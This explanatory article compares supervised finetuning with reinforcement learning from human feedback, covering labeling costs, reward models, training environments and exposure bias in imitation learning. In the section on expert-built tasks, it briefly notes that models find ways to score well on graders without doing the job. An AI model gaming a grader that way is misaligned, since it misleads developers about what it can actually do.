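# Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: demonstrations, distribution shift and evaluation

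## Two ways to finetune a language model

Finetuning adapts a language model to a particular use by training it further, after a much larger first round of training on general text. The two main methods that rely on people are supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In SFT, people write answers of the kind they want, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. In RLHF, the model produces answers, people judge which are better, and training makes the kind of answers they prefer more likely. ChatGPT and most later assistants were trained with both, which raises the question of what the judgments add that more written answers would not.

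### What a pretrained model does

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in its vocabulary, where tokens are words or pieces of words. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far, called the prefix, starts as the user's prompt and grows by one token at each step. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, which is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token.

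The first round of training, pretraining, sets these probabilities from an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, by raising the probability of whichever token came next. The resulting "base" model is good at continuing text, which is different from answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised in November 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a finetuned model, gave two sentences about Bush and stopped.

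Making a model larger does not fix this by itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the pretraining objective, which is to predict web pages rather than carry out a user's instructions. Training directly for what the user wants would require a formula for it, and for many requests nobody can write one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where it is hard to define explicitly what makes an answer funny. Both finetuning methods use data from people instead of such a formula.

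### Supervised finetuning

Under SFT, people supply the answer itself. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and they are going to cycle to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do. The prompt is this post, and the task is to summarise it in a sentence or two.

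A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to copy. In this example, the man who wrote the post had already written the demonstration, because Reddit users often end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). His began "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers to every sort of request, so they had to pay contractors to write demonstrations.

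Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the demonstrated answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The SFT loss on an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$ so as to make this sum small over the whole set of demonstrations. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, for a loss of 2.41. Most of it comes from the second token. Raising that token's probability to 0.4 would bring the loss down to 1.71.

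Because the probabilities of an answer's tokens multiply, the sum is also the negative log probability of the whole answer. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how finetuning improves reasoning, uses that form with the sign reversed, so that training maximises it. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, but for finetuning they change the text and some settings, such as using smaller steps. They also normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. In robotics the same idea is called behaviour cloning, where a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning.

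In each term of the formula, the prefix consists of the person's tokens, never the model's. Nothing in the sum marks which tokens are important. Stiennon and colleagues complained that the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model towards every demonstration, including poor ones. For example, the man's own summary leaves out that this is his first date ever, but SFT still makes that summary more probable.

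### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Under RLHF, people mostly read answers instead of writing them. The standard procedure has three steps. The table illustrates each step with the beach post and gives the number of prompts Ouyang and colleagues used at that step to finetune OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

| Step | What a person does with the post | What training adjusts | Prompts |
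|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | Writes a summary | The policy, to fit the written tokens | about 13,000 |
| 2. Reward modelling | Picks the better of two summaries, or ranks several | A reward model, to fit the judgments | 33,000 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Nothing | The policy, to raise the reward model's scores | 31,000 |

The second step needs answers to compare, and most of them come from the SFT model. For the beach post, Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries. Summary A, from their supervised model, says the poster is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what he should bring. Summary B, from a model that had been through all three steps, mentions that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. A labeler, a person hired to judge, reads the post and both summaries and says which is better. This judgment is called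 a comparison. The standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually make one by taking the SFT model and replacing its last layer, so that it produces a score where it used to produce probabilities for tokens. Labelers never supply scores, however, only choices. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers B to A as

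$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores B at 1.4 and A at 0.4, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers B is 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this calculation with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

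Fitting the reward model means making the choices that people actually made probable. With $y_w$ for the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the labeler picks B in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues used this property to shift the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

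People make mistakes on obvious choices more often than the formula allows, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per ranking. Their reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on, about the same rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

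In the third step no person is involved. The policy produces a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The score applies to the whole summary, not to each token. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

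an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy itself produces. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the probability that the policy now gives an answer with the probability that the SFT model gave it, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose training has made summary B, with its score of 1.4, twenty times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and B still counts for 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the penalty is 1.5, and B is worth less than an average human summary whose probability training had left alone.

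Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was fitted, where its scores are meaningful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while labelers judged the style of the continuations. Ouyang and colleagues added another term that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on some public tests.

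The main difference from the SFT loss is where $y$ comes from. SFT sums over answers that people wrote, while RLHF averages over answers that the policy generates. As Chaudhari and colleagues describe it, SFT imitates good summaries without any account of what makes them good, whereas RLHF tries to infer that standard from people's judgments and then trains the policy towards it. Unlike SFT, RLHF assumes that a single score can represent what people want from an answer, and that a network can learn to compute that score.

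### Origins

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and used about an hour of this feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined comparisons with demonstrations and beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and labelers who picked the best of four texts. About 5,000 judgments were enough to change the style of a story. For summaries, training on 60,000 judgments produced models that the researchers called "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers treated copying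 as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by using larger models, supervising labelers more closely and collecting about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, with about 40 contractors supplying the demonstrations and rankings. Later that year OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

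### The case for RLHF

The reasons that researchers give for going beyond SFT come down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Cost.** A demonstration costs more than a judgment, so a given budget buys more judgments.
2. **Exposure bias.** SFT trains the model to continue prefixes that people wrote, but in use the model continues prefixes of its own, where early errors can lead to further ones. Training on the model's own answers removes the mismatch.
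3. **Ease of evaluation.** Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so people can judge answers that they could not have written.

Therefore, for the same human effort, a model trained on judgments of its own answers will perform better than one trained only on demonstrations.

Christiano and colleagues already gave the first and third of these reasons in 2017. They wanted a method that took little of people's time and that worked where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, as with a robot that has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Stiennon and colleagues listed the mismatch between training and use as one fault of supervised training for summaries.

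The three premises do not all support the same thing. Cost and ease of evaluation are claims about people, and they would fail wherever judging an answer properly took as long as writing one. Exposure bias is a claim about the text a model trains on. Even if human judgments were expensive, it would still be a reason to train on the model's own answers, whoever or whatever scores them. For example, a program could score code by running a unit test, with no human judgment. The conclusion also requires the reward model to be a good enough stand-in for the people whose choices it fits, and none of the three premises guarantees that.

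Standard RLHF begins with SFT, so the two methods are not rivals. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the supervised model supplied the first summaries for labelers to compare, the starting point for both the reward model and the policy, and the fixed reference in the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues skipped SFT for summaries and started reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, but few followed them. Tülu 3, whose full recipe the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, starts with SFT on about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models. It then trains on about a million comparisons, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that still begin with a general round of SFT, then train separate specialist models and merge them. The practical question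 is therefore how far demonstrations alone can improve a model, and what judgments of its own answers add after that.

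## What a demonstration costs and what a judgment costs

The first premise in the case for RLHF is that a demonstration requires more resources than a judgment. We can compare the two by the labeler's time, the skill required, the information the model gets from each item, or the computing used in training. Judgments take less of a person's time, but each one carries much less information than a written answer, and training on them uses more computing. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI measured some of these tradeoffs.

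### Timing the two jobs

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels. A novel was too long for the model to read at once, so it summarised passages of about 600 tokens and then summarised the summaries. Labelers, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, either wrote a summary of a passage in up to 128 tokens or chose the better of two summaries by the model. The same trained people did both jobs under the same guidelines.

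Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 and comparing two summaries took 1.5. The labeler has to read the passage either way, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison would have taken 4, a saving of less than 40%.

Most of the time saved came from asking for several judgments after one reading. Labelers typically saw three summaries of a passage and compared them in all three possible pairs. This works out to 2.3 minutes per comparison, of which about 0.8 minutes was reading. In practice, each comparison took only 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues thought labelers might have saved time on summaries they had already read for another pair.

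Suppose reading takes $r$ minutes, writing $w$ and comparing $c$, and the labeler makes $k$ comparisons per reading. A demonstration then takes longer than a comparison by a factor of

$$\frac{r + w}{r/k + c}.$$

For the passages, the factor is 2.8 with three comparisons per reading and only 1.6 with one. As $r$ grows large next to $w$ and $c$, the factor approaches $k$. When most of the work is reading, judgments take less work than demonstrations only because the labeler makes several per reading.

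Whole books are the extreme case. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read one, and over an hour more to write a summary. Making a single comparison instead of writing a summary would save at most about 8% of that time, because the labeler would still have to read the book. When Wu and colleagues tested their finished models on 40 books, they had each reader write a summary and then rate summaries from several models, so they got many judgments from each reading. Later stages of the training task, where the input was a string of earlier summaries, fell in between. A demonstration there took 10 to 15 minutes, and so did a set of three comparisons.

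Labelers could also write several demonstrations after one reading. Wu and colleagues briefly tried this, asking for summaries of different lengths, but stopped because the results were too similar. Judgments about the same passage also overlap, so three of them provide less information than three judgments about separate passages.

### What an hour of each buys

A cheaper label is worth buying only if the model learns enough from it. Earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues did not settle whether judgments meet that condition. Their RLHF models beat supervised ones, but the demonstrations were summaries by Reddit users, and many of the summaries were poor. Supervised models trained on well-written demonstrations might have done as well as the RLHF models.

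Wu and colleagues tested this with a 6-billion-parameter model on passages from the openings of books. They trained three supervised models, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries from each of the two models trained on less data, making about as many comparisons as that model had demonstrations. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

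The table converts each dataset to labeler hours, at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 per comparison.

| Training data | Hours writing | Hours comparing | Total hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 542 | 192 | 733 | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | 0 | 1,083 | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,083 | 383 | 1,467 | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |
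| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | 0 | 2,167 | |

The mixed dataset took about a third less time at both scales. The resulting model was equally good at the smaller scale and better at the larger one. The time saved would have been only 19% if each comparison had needed its own reading instead of a shared one.

A team that already has 10,000 demonstrations could spend 1,083 hours on another 10,000, or 383 hours on 10,000 comparisons. In this experiment, the comparisons produced the better model. With only 5,000 demonstrations to start from, a comparison improved the model about as much as another demonstration did, and its only advantage was that it took less time. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more efficient once the model passes a certain level of quality. This is likely because a weak model produces two weak summaries, and choosing the better one conveys little about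 what a good summary looks like.

Every run began with demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons could replace them. It also covers only one task and one model size. The hours exclude time spent training labelers and checking their work. To check the work, Wu and colleagues often had a second labeler give detailed feedback.

### Information per judgment

The result is surprising given how little information a comparison contains. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. If one summary has a 95% chance of winning, the labeler's choice carries 0.29 bits on average. Ranking three summaries takes three comparisons but gives only log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, because there are six possible orders.

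Labelers' mistakes further reduce the information in a judgment. People who had read the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. If there is always a right answer, and each labeler finds it with the same probability and independently of the others, 80% agreement means each is right about 89% of the time. A single judgment then provides about half a bit of information about which summary is better.

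The SFT loss measures the information in a demonstration. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits the model would need to reproduce the answer. The three-token answer in the earlier example, with a loss of 2.41 in natural logarithms, carries 3.5 bits. A summary of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, would carry 174 bits. Wu and colleagues say a demonstration potentially carries thousands of bits.

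The comparisons improved the model more than the demonstrations did, although each comparison carries far less information. On these numbers, 10,000 comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits, enough to store 1,250 characters of plain English text, while 10,000 demonstrations at 174 bits each would carry about 1.7 million bits.

The likely explanation is that most of the bits in a demonstration record choices that have little to do with quality, such as the order of events in a sentence, and SFT gives these the same weight as the rest. A comparison is a direct judgment of quality, and it concerns two summaries that the model itself produced, so it bears on choices the model actually makes. (Correcting only the faulty tokens in a model's answer falls somewhere between the two.)

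The reward model also lets a developer use each judgment many times. For most of their project, Wu and colleagues used 150,000 training episodes in a reinforcement learning run, and the reward model scored one summary per episode. With 10,000 comparisons, that is 15 scored summaries for every human choice. The extra scores add no information about what people want, but they apply what the reward model has learned to summaries that no person has read.

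### Skill and wages

A label costs the labeler's hourly wage multiplied by the time the label takes. If the same person writes demonstrations and judges answers, the wage is the same for both, so whichever takes less time is cheaper. Skill changes the comparison only if people who couldn't write a good answer can still judge one, because a developer can then hire judges at a lower wage.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't try to save money in this way when they hired contractors for InstructGPT. They tested candidates on both jobs, looking for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for written answers to sensitive prompts. They generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, though labelers sometimes used a translation service to judge answers to simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

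Specialists now earn far more than general annotators. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, recruiters offer up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, an answer that takes 6.5 minutes to write costs $43, and a comparison that takes 2.3 minutes costs $15. The comparison would cost $1.70 if someone earning $45 an hour could make it equally well. A real legal question would take much longer to answer or to judge, and checking an answer might require looking up the same cases as writing it.

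Rates for similar work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical field, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. These are advertised rates, which may differ from actual pay, and jobs within a field may differ in difficulty. Even so, the choice of platform can affect the price of a label more than the choice between writing and comparing, which made a 2.8-fold difference for the book passages.

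### Data and computing in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built some of the roughly 13,000 InstructGPT demonstrations by recombining examples from the same instruction, so labelers wrote fewer than 13,000 separately. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote and 39 for customers' prompts. The median contractor-written prompt was 324 tokens long, so much of the work of writing a demonstration must have been reading.

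Customers supplied four-fifths of the 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Each ranking of four to nine answers yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the data contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. As with the summaries, the pairs overlap, so a full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They fixed this by handling all the pairs from one ranking together, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each answer only once.

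The reinforcement learning stage used computation instead of labeler time. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a thousand trillion operations per second. The largest InstructGPT model took 60, about twelve times as much. One reason is that in reinforcement learning the policy has to generate every answer it trains on, token by token, whereas SFT trains on finished text.

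OpenAI had spent 3,640 petaflop/s-days on pretraining GPT-3. SFT added 0.13% to that, and reinforcement learning added 1.6%. In 2022, a developer who could afford to pretrain such a model could easily afford the compute for either.

OpenAI's finetuning prices also reflect this difference. According to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, OpenAI charges for supervised finetuning by the number of tokens in the dataset, but for reinforcement finetuning by the time it takes, at $100 an hour for o4-mini. A customer can work out the cost of SFT from the data, while the cost of reinforcement finetuning also depends on how many answers the model has to produce and how long it takes to produce them.

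### What developers now pay experts to produce

Much of the expert work that developers buy in 2026 is writing the standards and tests that an automatic evaluator then applies, rather than plain demonstrations or comparisons. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) explains why. Training on human ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception, because a program can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work.

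One of these professionals is Katya, a former content marketer whose work AI had largely automated. She answered an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour and ended up at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $135 and give the developer both a demonstration and a rubric for scoring other answers. Katya's next project was closer to ordinary evaluation. She rated real conversations on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

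Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. In November 2026 its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous year's. Some of its jobs consist entirely of making tests. One Mercor listing, *Geophysics Expert* (AITraining.jobs), is for someone to design and review benchmarks based on real mineral exploration data.

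Developers also buy training environments, simulated workplaces in which a model can practise a job. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people who build or use them. A typical environment is a copy of a website such as Airbnb. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. A program called a grader then checks the result. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites.

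| What the developer buys | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A geophysicist's time for designing tests | $80 to $90 an hour | AITraining.jobs |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much as those who share. Engineers can build the environments, but good tasks depend more on knowledge of the field and experience with current models. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found experts fairly easy to hire. It was harder to manage them, check their work and make sure they hadn't handed it to a language model.

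A task costs far more than a single comparison, but it can score any number of attempts with no further human work. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and that a developer uses the task in five runs, for a total of 320 attempts. A $200 task then costs 63 cents per scored attempt, and a $2,000 task costs $6.25.

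With so many attempts, computing becomes a large part of the cost. Erdil and colleagues expected a single attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4, each attempt would cost $7.50. A run would cost $480 per task, and all five runs would cost $2,400. They argued that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 training on it, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it stood to gain from higher prices. Some months later, Barber and Denain found a price range that was mostly lower than predicted.

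The computing estimate is also uncertain. A public price normally includes a profit margin, so a developer's own costs may be well below it. An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. A reader replied that this was at least ten times too low. Either way, computing for a hard task can cost as much as the task itself. For whole companies, computing is the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

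For some tasks, the grader costs more than the demonstration. A grader often needs many revisions before models stop finding ways to score well without doing the job. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the model learns nothing from attempts that all get the same score. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible. The developer can check by paying a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, which means paying for a demonstration to test the task.

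SFT needs only one good attempt to copy, and no grader, so it is more practical where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One person Barber and Denain interviewed had seen SFT used increasingly to train models to alternate between reasoning and using tools. Developers also use models' successful attempts at a task, not just people's, as demonstrations for further training.

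## Exposure bias: training on human text, running on the model's own

The second premise in the case for RLHF is exposure bias, the mismatch between the human-written prefixes a model sees during SFT and the prefixes it generates itself in use. If early errors lead to later ones, the problem should be worst in long answers. Robotics researchers described the same problem in self-driving vehicles about 25 years before it was named in language modelling, and the evidence that it causes serious harm is still stronger for vehicles than for text.

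### What the term covers

In the beach example, the demonstration begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and SFT trains the model to continue from those words. Suppose that, when deployed, the model instead begins with "My girlfriend and I". This is already wrong, because the two have only just met, and no demonstration for the post shows how to continue from it. The model might invent details of a long relationship to match, or it might return to the facts.

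Let $d_{\text{human}}$ be the distribution of prefixes in the demonstrations, and $d_\pi$ the distribution of prefixes that the model produces for the same prompts. Exposure bias exists whenever the two differ. To measure the harm, let $\ell(s)$ be the model's error at a prefix $s$, meaning how far its next-token probabilities are from those of a competent writer who had to continue from the same words. The harm is then

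$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{human}}}[\ell(s)].$$

Both averages use the same prompts, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar prompts. A model finetuned to summarize Reddit posts may do badly on a legal contract from the first token, and training on its own summaries of Reddit posts wouldn't fix that.

The right-hand average is ordinary prediction error, the mistakes a model makes even when a person wrote the whole prefix. The SFT loss on held-out demonstrations measures it. Without this error there would be no exposure bias, because a model that matched human writers exactly would also produce the same prefixes as they do.

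Exposure bias is supposed to make errors compound. One mistake takes the model to an unfamiliar prefix, where another mistake is more likely, so the error rate rises along the answer. This is easy to confuse with the effect of length alone, which makes an error more likely somewhere in a long answer even if the error rate stays constant. A model with a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. A model trained entirely on its own text would have the same trouble with long answers unless its error rate fell.

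### Learning to drive from a careful driver

Around 1990, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a modified Chevy van. It took in a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels and output a steering direction. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to copy the steering. Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the data doesn't show how to steer back after drifting, as the network sometimes will when it drives by itself.

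Pomerleau solved this by creating the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. For each image, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's path. Trained this way, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never encountered.

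Text has no equivalent of this geometry. A program can work out how a road would look from a metre further left and which way to steer from there, but it generally can't work out what a good writer would put after a false sentence.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes what happens without such examples. A simple linear formula, fitted to a person's steering, steered a kart in a racing game from images of the game, and the kart fell off the track three or four times a lap. It failed on images that it reached through its own steering and that the person's laps hardly ever contained. More laps by the same person didn't help. The formula was not too simple, because the same kind of formula did well with better training data. It also hadn't just memorised the training laps, because it predicted the person's steering on new images almost as accurately as on old ones.

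### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how severe this problem can become. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given situation. A learner that copies the expert picks the wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches.

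Imagine the learner and the expert starting from the same place. They stay together until the learner's first error. The probability that this error has happened by a given step is at most the sum of the error rates up to that step, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the error, assume the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost, so

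$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. The length enters twice because a longer task has more steps at which the first error can occur and also more steps for that error to spoil.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. The exact figure is lower. If the error rate is the same at every step and the learner never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is

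$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

This is about half the bound because the first error, when there is one, comes on average about halfway through. If the learner recovers immediately from every error, the expected number of errors is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. The table also includes an intermediate case, where an off-course learner has a 10% chance of recovering at each step.

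| Recovery | Bad steps in 100 | Bad steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.9 | 368 |
| 10% chance at each step | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| At once | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Making the task ten times as long multiplies the number of bad steps by 75 if the learner never recovers, but only by about ten in the other two cases. Even slow recovery removes most of the damage on a long task. Bagnell makes the same point by interpreting $T$ as an effective time horizon, meaning how long one mistake can have consequences, rather than as the number of decisions. In the middle row, this horizon is about ten steps, however long the task is.

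In some problems, the number of wrong items does grow with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A mistake makes all later items wrong until a second mistake happens to correct them. With the same error rate and 100 items, the formula for this example gives 4.7 wrong items.

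Text differs from these examples in two ways. A writer usually has many acceptable next words, so a word that differs from the demonstration is not necessarily an error. One poor word also doesn't have to make the rest of an answer bad. The bound therefore describes what could happen to a language model, and we can only find out how often it does by measuring.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner actually gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

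1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns to copy these demonstrations.
2. The current policy performs the task while a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations. The policy stays in control, so these answers serve only as training data.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
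5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The final choice is the policy that did best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

The improved bound needs one more quantity. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a run in which the expert does everything. Then let the learner do the first step, then the first two, and so on until it does all $T$. Each change adds at most $u$ times the probability that the learner errs at the step it has just taken over. If $\varepsilon$ is now the learner's average error rate in situations that it reaches by itself, the total is

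$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

With $u = 1$, the earlier numbers give a bound of 0.1 extra bad steps, and with $u = 10$ they give 1. But if one wrong action can ruin everything after it, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger can teach a learner to recover only from mistakes that the expert could have recovered from.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ may also be higher than before, because the learner has to handle a wider range of situations. According to Bagnell, either the growing collection of examples becomes too hard to fit, or one of the policies will imitate the expert well. The proof requires the training loss to be convex, which it isn't for neural networks, but Bagnell reports that the method often works anyway.

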